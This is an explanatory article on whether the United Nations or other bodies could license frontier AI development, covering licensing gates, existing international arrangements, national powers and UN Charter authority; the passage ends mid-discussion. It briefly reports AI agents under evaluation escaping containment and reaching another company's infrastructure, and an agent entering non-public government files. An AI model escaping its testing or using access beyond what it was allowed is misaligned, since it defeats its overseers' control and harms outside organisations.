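# Could the United Nations License the Development of Artificial Intelligence? Powers, Precedents and Models of International Governance

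## What it would mean to license AI development internationally

No international body can license the development of artificial intelligence or block it worldwide. States could create such a body, but it would have only the powers they gave it. A licence here means permission that a developer must obtain before lawfully beginning an activity, and that an authority can refuse or withdraw. National regulators already license aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants in this way. It is an open question whether anything similar could work across borders for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

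Governments have begun to discuss international oversight of AI. In September 2026, 22 political leaders endorsed a call, launched by Finland and Norway, for UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross defined levels of capability. The call creates no agency, according to the Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it. Two months later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with independent oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit in Barbados where he spoke did not aim to produce a treaty or binding rules. The framework described by the UN's technology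 envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, falls short of a global licence. He said it should help each country build its own means of assessing and managing risk, according to Mediafax, in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

For now, national governments hold the power to stop a model. In June 2026 a US directive required the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, as Biometric Update recounts in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Accascina (2026) writes in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the White House decided both the suspension and the later selective release, and that no multilateral body has the technical staff to examine a laboratory's work.

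### From chips to deployment, and four places for a gate

A gate is any point at which a project must stop until it meets some condition, whether or not anyone issues a formal licence. The possible locations for gates depend on how developers build a model.

Developers start with hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that they need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The chips sit in a data centre that the developer owns or rents. Developers use them for the training run, the computation that produces a model from data. In pre-training, the first and most computationally intensive stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers then refine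 the model, alternating further training with tests until it meets their specifications. Finally, they connect it to tools and an interface and deploy it, making it available inside or outside the company.

States could require permission at the earliest stage, before anyone buys, exports or installs AI chips in bulk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites one such plan, Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. Some governments already restrict such exports for their own purposes. By 2023, US, Japanese and Dutch export controls prevented the sale of certain AI chips and chipmaking machines to China, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) records. Chips are easier to control than software because they are physical objects. But they also have many harmless uses, and permission to own them determines little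 about what the owner will train.

Requiring approval before a training run begins places the control closer to the point where the danger arises. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a US system modelled on the approval of aircraft designs. A company would apply for a "training authorization" with details of the model, a timetable, an estimate of how its capabilities would grow, and proof of agreed safety and security measures. The regulator would monitor the run, during which it and the company would draw up the requirements for the finished model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds an international layer, in which national regulators would approve runs in advance, an International AI Agency would monitor those national regimes, and access to advanced chips would give states a reason to take part.

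The third possible place is deployment, as with medicines, which companies can sell only after testing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that a gate here may come too late if it is the only one, because thieves can take a model before its release and companies use new models internally long before the public sees them. The incidents of 2026 support this argument. In July, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face, before any customer had used them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats access through a developer's servers and the release of weights as separate gates. Releasing weights deserves more caution because nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

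The last of the four gates would apply to states, not companies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries' regulation and leave firms and projects to national regulators. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to export specialised chips to them. This approach, called jurisdictional certification, is modelled on the bodies that oversee states' rules on civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. It does not require foreign inspectors to enter laboratories, but it depends on each state policing its own companies honestly and competently.

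License requirements for chips and training runs both assume that a dangerous model needs a great deal of hardware. That is true for whoever first builds the most capable model, but less so for developers who follow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Developers can also reduce the computing they need through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

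### A licence and the rules that resemble it

Suppose a company, Fennmark, has its offices in one country and rents a data centre in another. It plans to start a large training run on 1 March and release the model in the autumn. What it may do depends on the kind of rule in force.

| Rule | What Fennmark must do | What happens on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Enter its name, data centre or planned run in an official register | The run begins |
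| Notification | Tell a regulator about the plan, perhaps with a risk assessment | The run begins, even if the regulator dislikes the plan |
| Testing | Let evaluators examine the model before release | The run begins; the release waits for the tests, but not necessarily for good results |
| Licence | Apply, submit evidence of safety and wait for a decision | The run begins only if the regulator has agreed |
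| Ban | Abandon the run, since no application could succeed | No run, then or later |
| Pause | Wait, with every other developer covered, for a set date or condition | No run yet |

Testing is the easiest of these to mistake for a licence. The September call by world leaders includes mandatory testing before deployment. If a bad result would stop Fennmark from releasing its model, whoever judges the results is in effect issuing licences. If Fennmark may release the model anyway, the test only provides information and perhaps embarrasses the company. The British and American institutes that test frontier models today do so under voluntary agreements with the laboratories, so their work is not a licence in either sense.

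Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes an alternative to licensing. Under his November 2026 proposal, as described by Biometric Update, developers of models with serious cyberattack skills would notify a regulator confidentially, assess and reduce the risks, and limit who gets access. Fines are another option, but they punish a breach after it happens, while a licence is meant to prevent it. *Frontier AI Regulation* reserves licences for the highest-risk activities, where other methods look inadequate, partly because rules made too early can lock in a poor understanding of the technology. In 2023, when models were far weaker than today's, it warned that licensing could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

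A ban can also be hard to distinguish from a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines a cap on the computing power that a developer may use for training, which states would raise in steps as they met agreed conditions. Under such a cap, Fennmark could train a small model without permission but could not train a large one. No official would assess its particular case, whereas a licensing authority would have to. Finke also points out that a cap would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve models trained within the limit.

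Under an international licensing system, either an international body would decide on Fennmark's application, or national regulators would decide under rules that states had agreed on. In the second case, someone would have to settle which country's regulator is responsible, the one where Fennmark has its offices or the one where the chips are running.

### Where international authority comes from

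The strongest source is a treaty, an agreement that binds in international law only the states that consent to it. A treaty normally reaches a company like Fennmark through the law of a member state, so each member would have to pass and enforce its own legislation.

A state can also withdraw its consent. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which Finke quotes, lets a state leave a treaty on the terms that the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties agree. If a treaty is silent about leaving, a state generally has no right to withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify under an AI treaty, but thinks a likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of building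 more advanced AI than the members.

States can also act through organisations they already have. An organisation's decisions have only the force its founding treaty gives them, which for most bodies is modest. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. It could not have passed a resolution obliging Fennmark to apply for a licence. The Security Council is an exception because it can bind states in matters of peace and security.

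Non-binding commitments, such as declarations, pledges and recommendations, create no legal duty to comply. In 2024 all 193 UN members adopted one, the Global Digital Compact, which promises closer cooperation on AI. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for new bodies, observes that such norms are vaguer and harder to enforce than law but can still influence behaviour. It also notes that US policy has drifted away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. Such an agreement could not give an international body the legal power to refuse a licence, but it may help bring about a treaty that does.

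A "UN licence" for AI could come from the UN itself, from an existing agency with an expanded mandate or from an entirely new organisation, and each would need a different legal step. The UN has near-universal membership and a remit that includes peace, development and human rights. Its specialised agencies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, are legally separate, each with its own founding treaty, budget and technical field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also has its own statute and reports to the UN, but it is not a specialised agency. Smaller groups such as the G7, the G20 and BRICS are informal coalitions of states that can often move faster because their members already agree on more. Trager and colleagues suggest that a licensing regime might have to start in a small group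 and admit others later.

### The case for acting together, and the problem of consent

Much of the case for international licensing rests on harm that crosses borders. People anywhere can use a model online or download an open-weight one, and someone could design a pathogen with AI in one country and release it in another. In a milder case, Australia's prime minister confirmed in September 2026 that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had got into non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review found that the agent had not accessed any sensitive personal data. Licensing Australian developers would not have prevented the intrusion. The UN's scientific panel suggested in its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

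The other half of the case for international licensing is that a state acting alone may give up the benefits of a model while much of the risk remains. If Fennmark's home country refuses it a licence, the company may move the training run abroad, or a foreign rival may train a similar model first. Governments know this, and opponents of AI regulation already argue that it would make their countries less competitive.

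National rules are uneven. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else, including how they decide which models to cover. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the public record of 24 countries and found that, on several measures, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements. One of those measures covers permission constraints and control of deployment. These findings favour common standards, but they also suggest caution about jurisdictional certification, since many states do not yet have much to certify.

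Not everyone thinks AI development should be licensed internationally. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that countries should do whatever they can at national level. She thinks the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, for example by monitoring AI incidents. This division of labour is reasonable for most AI, but less convincing for a model whose failure could do serious damage in countries that had no part in approving it.

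The basic difficulty is getting the consent of the few states that host frontier developers. A licensing system would chiefly restrain them, and international law offers no easy way to bind them against their will. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that a few companies and their host governments hold the brakes. Trade pressure of the kind Trager and colleagues propose might bring in a state that needs foreign chips and markets, but it would have less effect on one that already has the laboratories and the hardware. States have accepted intrusive controls before. Finke attributes their acceptance of IAEA inspections to a strong belief that nuclear war would be intolerable, and it is much less certain whether governments now fear AI in the same way.

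A working permission system would need six things:

1. Legal authority, from a new treaty or an existing power, for some body to require permission.
2. A rule that identifies which chips, training runs or models need a licence.
3. A decision-maker with criteria for granting a licence and the power to refuse or withdraw one.
4. Verification, so that states can detect a developer who trains without permission.
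5. Penalties for those who ignore a refusal, and some way of dealing with non-parties.
6. The consent of the states that host the leading developers and control the supply of chips.

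## What international bodies can do about AI today

Existing international bodies can study AI, bring governments together and publish principles. Some can examine a frontier model if its developer gives them access. None can order a developer to stop, although the European Union, China and the United States can each do so within their own jurisdictions.

| Arrangement | Who belongs | Does it bind? | Can it inspect? | Can it stop a model? |
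|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts who report to all UN members | No | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and civil society attending | No | No | No |
| Framework proposed at Bridgetown | Open to all UN members, but not yet negotiated | No, according to the UN's envoy | Undecided | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it, in Europe or elsewhere | Yes, except on national security and defence | No | No |
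| OECD principles and G7 code of conduct | Mostly wealthy democracies, plus companies that volunteer | No | No | No |
| G20 Carolina Principles | The G20 economies | No | No | No |
| AI summits | A different list of signers each time | No | No | No, though some companies promised to stop themselves |
| Network of AI safety institutes | About ten governments | No | Only if the developer agrees | No |
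| Paris Call | 18 national leaders and 11 AI executives by 23 November 2026 | No | Only if the developer agrees | No, though developers promise to be able to shut models down |
| EU AI Act | The 27 EU members | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the EU market |
| China's filing system | China | Yes | Yes, before public launch | Yes, in China |
| US export controls | United States | Yes | No | Yes, by cutting off foreign users |

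### The United Nations

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by Secretary-General Guterres, concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an AI agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement. It also found that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. Instead, it proposed what it thought the UN could do within a year: set up a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small coordinating office, and adopt four other measures on standards, training, funding and data.

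Its members did not rule an agency out for good. They wrote that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with the powers the members had declined to recommend. Such an institution could be justified, for example, if someone might be on the way to building AI that nobody could control or contain, if systems were in circulation that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if AI showed signs of "superintelligence", which the members did not see in the systems of 2024. They added that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to emerge.

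The prospect of uncontainable AI has been harder to dismiss since the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, but OpenAI's agents were traceable, and a single escape from a test falls well short of a system that nobody can contain. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether the condition now holds, and nobody is responsible for deciding. The advisory body left it to member states to decide whether to start a formal process.

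Even the agency that the advisory body sketched would not have issued licences. Its possible functions included setting safety standards, monitoring systems that could threaten international peace, investigating incidents, verifying that states keep their obligations and coordinating emergency responses, but not granting permission to train or release a model. The advisory body came closest to licensing when it said that the world might eventually need some mechanism to formalise "red lines" if AI regulation is to be enforceable.

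*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, based its argument for working through the UN largely on membership. Of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the first two AI summits, seven countries had joined all and 118, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

In August 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both proposed by the advisory body. The Assembly appointed the panel's members the following February, according to UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. In its *Preliminary Report* of mid-2026, the panel described its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can tell governments that a danger exists and how strong the evidence is,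 but telling them to require licences would exceed its mandate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a separate group of experts, also makes no specific policy recommendations.

The panel found no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. It also found that regulators need solid evidence to act well, but the technology changes faster than they can get it. This matters particularly for licensing, because a regulator that must justify each refusal needs evidence about the specific model, and the panel's work suggests that this evidence will often be incomplete when the decision is due.

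The panel devoted a brief in September to the Hugging Face incident. The panel could assess what the case implied for human control of AI, but it has no power to demand records from OpenAI or question its staff. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents but has similarly limited powers. Its AI-generated entry on the case, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face* (2026), mentions an official investigation, but the investigator was the US state of Alabama, not an international body.

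In a later brief on countries' ability to test AI for themselves, the panel found that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). An international licence based on tests in English and Chinese could therefore approve a model that is unsafe for many of the people using it.

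The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told delegates that the panel would supply the evidence and the Dialogue had to provide direction, according to the UN's text of his speech. He wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Ministers were joined by executives from Microsoft, Google and Infosys, as Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not* reported beforehand. By Guterres's count, 111 of the participating countries had never before joined an international discussion of AI. However, the Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Its next session is in New York in May 2027.

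#### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres went further at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November 2026. He called for a risk management framework that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency requirements, help for countries that cannot manage these alone, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. His proposal does not specify what would happen if an evaluator found a model dangerous, so this oversight could be the beginning of a licensing system or only produce a series of published reports.

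His envoy, Gill, said of the framework in the week before the summit, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). He told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that he expected countries to make different choices but hoped for some common features: comparable evaluations, shared terminology, stronger national testing and the exchange of information about serious incidents and near misses.

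Gill's proposal in Singapore in October comes closer to licensing. He called for minimum standards for testing AI, similar to those in accounting, and for certified independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*. Auditors could not ban a model, but if national regulators refused to admit models without a clean audit, the certificate would work much like a licence, and the UN would not need any power over companies. Singapore's foreign minister had gone further in September, proposing a UN framework convention on AI safety, which would be a treaty.

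The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit"* described it as a political appeal without firm financial commitments. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a capacity-building fund, but the declaration names no donors.

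Money matters because many governments could not enforce a common standard if they had one. Gill cited World Bank figures that put the number of computer security incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. A framework that leaves testing to national authorities would at first depend on this uneven capacity.

Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a laboratory's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes, and that it should be a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported. A small state could write such a term into its contracts without waiting for a treaty. The term would protect only the buyer, and a developer might give up a small market rather than accept it. Developers would be more likely to accept the term if a group of small states insisted on it.

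Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to see the framework through. Governments can take it up at the Dialogue in May 2027, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and a G20 summit in Manchester in December. Support for stronger oversight has grown. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian-Finnish call for a new institution.

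### Agreements outside the UN

The only treaty among the agreements outside the UN is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the United States and Britain signed at once. By the time Canada signed in February 2025, 11 countries and the EU had already done so, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. The convention becomes binding only through ratification, and enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

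The convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations directly or address the risks by other suitable means. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although they must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development on systems that are not yet in use.

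With those exceptions, the convention would hardly affect Fennmark's training run. The closest it comes to a power to stop AI is requiring each party to assess for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A conference of the parties reviews how the convention is working, but it has no inspectors and cannot overrule a government that sees no need for a ban. The convention does show that states on several continents can agree on binding language about AI, provided it leaves each in charge of its own security and companies.

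Governments have been more willing to agree on principles. The OECD adopted a set in 2019, and in 2023 the G7 adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. Participating companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers, which makes the companies' practices easier to compare. Nobody checks whether the answers match what the companies do, and a company that stops answering faces no penalty.

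The G20 has recently moved in the opposite direction from the UN. In September 2026 all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles, an American text that favours separate rules for each sector and asks governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Leaders are due to adopt the principles formally at their December summit in Florida, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. The principles are not binding, so G20 members can still set up an AI agency. France and Canada endorsed them and, about two months later, signed the Paris Call, which asks for clearer rules on frontier models, so endorsing such a declaration seems to constrain a government very little.

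#### The summits and the safety institutes

The AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, where a group of mostly Western governments agreed with leading developers on a plan for testing new frontier models, according to Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that resembles a private licensing rule. Each would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

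The Seoul promise is weak because each company writes its own rule, applies it to its own model and decides whether it has complied, with a commercial reason to be lenient at each step. The promise gave no government the right to overrule the company.

Later summits drew more countries but dealt less with safety. In Paris in February 2025, 58 countries, including China, signed a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025). The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, as published by Digital Watch, merely noted the "voluntary commitments" launched at Bletchley and Seoul. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, India's technology minister hoped for more than 80 endorsements of the final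 declaration. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, said there that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, according to Common Dreams' *Bucking 'Huge Consensus' at India Summit* (2026).

The summits also led several governments to found AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. The institutes formed an international network in 2024, with ten founding members including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. Some have more technical skill than any UN body, and a future licensing authority would probably need to borrow their staff. But the network gives its members no right to enter a laboratory, so they depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

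#### The Paris Call

The newest of these agreements is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched on 9 November 2026. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it that day, along with the heads of ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral (Haber, *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi*, 2026). By 20 November the UN counted 17 states and ten developers as signers. On 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta were not among the first signers.

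According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, companies that sign the declaration agree to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warning of serious incidents and shut systems down when things go wrong. Signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models. These commitments are useful, and a licensing system would also need most of them. However, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without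 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles. If a large market adopted that policy, a voluntary pledge would become something close to a licence to sell, enforced by existing customs and competition authorities. The signatories have not agreed to impose this condition.

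### Who can stop a model

The EU comes closest to having an international authority over frontier models, because its law applies directly in 27 countries. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it, but does not have to wait for a reply. Even if Fennmark planned to sell its model in Europe, it could therefore start its training run on 1 March as intended.

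After that, the Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself, if necessary by accessing its source code. It can ask the developer to reduce a risk, to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows such fines from 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' obligations began.

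The Commission can remove a model from a large market, but this is not a licensing power because it does not approve models in advance. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also largely excludes models still in development, so if Fennmark trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research, the Commission might have no grounds to intervene. A model that the Commission had withdrawn could also remain on sale outside the EU.

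China has something closer to a licence for deployment. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. A company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before opening it to the public. This is legally a filing, but officials test the service and can send the application back, and the company may not launch until they accept it. They had accepted about 300 services by the end of 2024.

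The assessment focuses on a model's output, including whether it contains politically forbidden content. It was not designed to detect an ability to carry out cyberattacks or a tendency to evade human control. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so they do not require approval before a training run. They do show that a regulator can examine many models individually without halting a national industry, which opponents of licensing often doubt.

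The United States has no licensing law for AI models, yet its government has imposed the most far-reaching stop on their use so far. The June 2026 order against Anthropic rested on export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone, so one government's decision cut off users around the world within hours.

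Anthropic complied but objected. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), the company said the government believed someone had found a way around the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5, and that the government had described the method only verbally. Anthropic considered the flaw minor and said other companies' models could do the same things. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint shows how an emergency order differs from a licensing system. Nobody had published the standard that the model failed, so Anthropic could not have known in advance how to meet it.

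Members of Congress have proposed more regular procedures. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Transformer describes only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as requiring approval before an advanced model is released, which would make it a full licensing law. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

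### The talks on autonomous weapons

The UN has come closest to negotiating a binding rule on AI in its talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. They set up a formal group of experts, which first met in 2017, and later asked it to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to conclude a treaty by that year.

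Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, the parties extended the talks until 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung. Guterres repeated in Barbados that he wants a ban, and called the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable".

In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and three voted against. But Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations, and the group negotiating on these weapons in Geneva works by consensus, so a few military powers can hold up a text that most states would accept. Negotiators also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much human control is enough. A treaty to license AI would face similar disagreements about which models are dangerous and what evidence of safety a regulator should accept.

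Military AI is especially hard to regulate because states are reluctant to limit weapons that their rivals may be building. Civilian models might be easier. Governments have tried to keep the two separate. The Bridgetown discussions left out military uses, and both the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act exempt defence. This is difficult with general-purpose models, since a company and an army can use the same one. If an international licensing system had the same exemption, a government could avoid needing a licence by declaring a training run to be a defence project.

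## What power the UN has to require permission

Suppose states wanted to require UN approval before anyone could start a training run above a set size. The United Nations Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, does not mention licences for companies, so states would have to adapt powers designed for other purposes. They could ask the General Assembly for a resolution, ask the Security Council for a binding decision, or negotiate a new treaty.

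### The General Assembly can recommend

Each of the 193 UN members has one vote in the General Assembly. Article 10 of the Charter lets the Assembly discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations about it. Recommendations on peace and security need a two-thirds majority, but even a unanimous recommendation is not binding. Under Article 25, members promise to carry out the Security Council's decisions, but the Charter contains no such promise for the Assembly. If a question of peace and security requires action, the Assembly must refer it to the Council.

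The Assembly's binding decisions mostly concern the UN itself, such as its budget and each member's share of the cost. Article 22 also allows it to create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up and pay for an office that examined training plans and published an opinion on each. Fennmark might apply to the office, perhaps because its insurers or customers wanted to see the opinion, but the Assembly could not compel it to apply or to accept the result.

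If the Assembly adopted the rule on training runs by 150 votes to five, Fennmark could still lawfully begin its run on 1 March. The resolution would affect Fennmark only if a state with authority over the company wrote the rule into national law. Over many years, a practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it can become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. But a state that objects from the start can generally avoid being bound, and AI is developing much faster than custom usually does.

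Even recommendations can divide UN members. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, notes that five countries, including India and Russia, opposed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and eight, including China, abstained. He expects more disagreement over vaguer AI risks, and prefers voluntary frameworks developed by existing UN agencies to a new global AI agency.

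The Assembly is more useful for starting talks. Article 13 requires it to encourage the development of international law, and another UN organ, the Economic and Social Council, can prepare draft treaties and call conferences. The UN can also begin negotiations to create a new specialised agency.

### The Security Council can give orders

The Security Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. To impose a rule on states that had not agreed to it, the Council would use Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace.

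The Security Council would first have to determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat, which leaves the Council wide discretion. An AI agent that had disabled hospitals in several countries would probably qualify. Fennmark's run would be a harder case because it has not yet started and has harmed nobody. The Council might still declare that uncontrolled training of the most capable models is a threat in itself. While deciding what to do, it could call on the states involved to take provisional measures under Article 40, such as delaying the run.

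Article 41 then allows the Council to order measures that do not involve armed force. The Charter's examples include cutting economic relations and communications, wholly or in part, but the list is not exhaustive. The Council could order every member to stop supplying chips to a particular data centre, or to disconnect it from foreign networks. Article 25 would require all members to comply, even those that voted against the measure or had no seat on the Council. Under Article 103, this duty would override any conflicting treaty, including a trade agreement.

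If such measures were inadequate, Article 42 would permit action by air, sea or land forces. The founders expected members to provide troops to the Council through special agreements, but members never concluded any, so in practice the Council authorises willing states to act. Few governments would consider bombing a data centre because its operator lacked a permit, so the power matters here mainly because it shows how far the Council's legal authority extends.

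Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and a government might argue that a company training a model on its territory is such a matter. But the article exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so this objection largely fails once the Council has found a threat under Article 39 and ordered such measures.

The larger obstacle is Article 27, which requires nine votes for a decision of this kind, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. In practice, any of the five can veto a decision by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it is ordering measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto action against itself or its own companies.

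The veto makes the Security Council very unlikely to adopt a rule on large training runs. The United States, China, Britain, France and Russia would each have to vote for it or abstain, and the first two have most of the leading developers. If the Council did adopt the rule, it would bind every UN member at once, which no other route could achieve.

### Whether the Council can make general law

Even if the five permanent members agreed, some lawyers would doubt that the Council can legally impose a permanent rule on the whole world. Marschik (2005) writes in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* that it had not done so before 2001. In the 1990s the Council set up war crimes tribunals, marked out borders and administered territories, but he argues that these activities all related to a conflict in a specific place.

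Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, in which it decided that "all States shall" freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts, deny them safe haven and make it a crime to finance terrorism. The duties had no end date and applied to terrorism anywhere. The Council created a committee of all its members to monitor compliance and called on governments to report within 90 days. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001).

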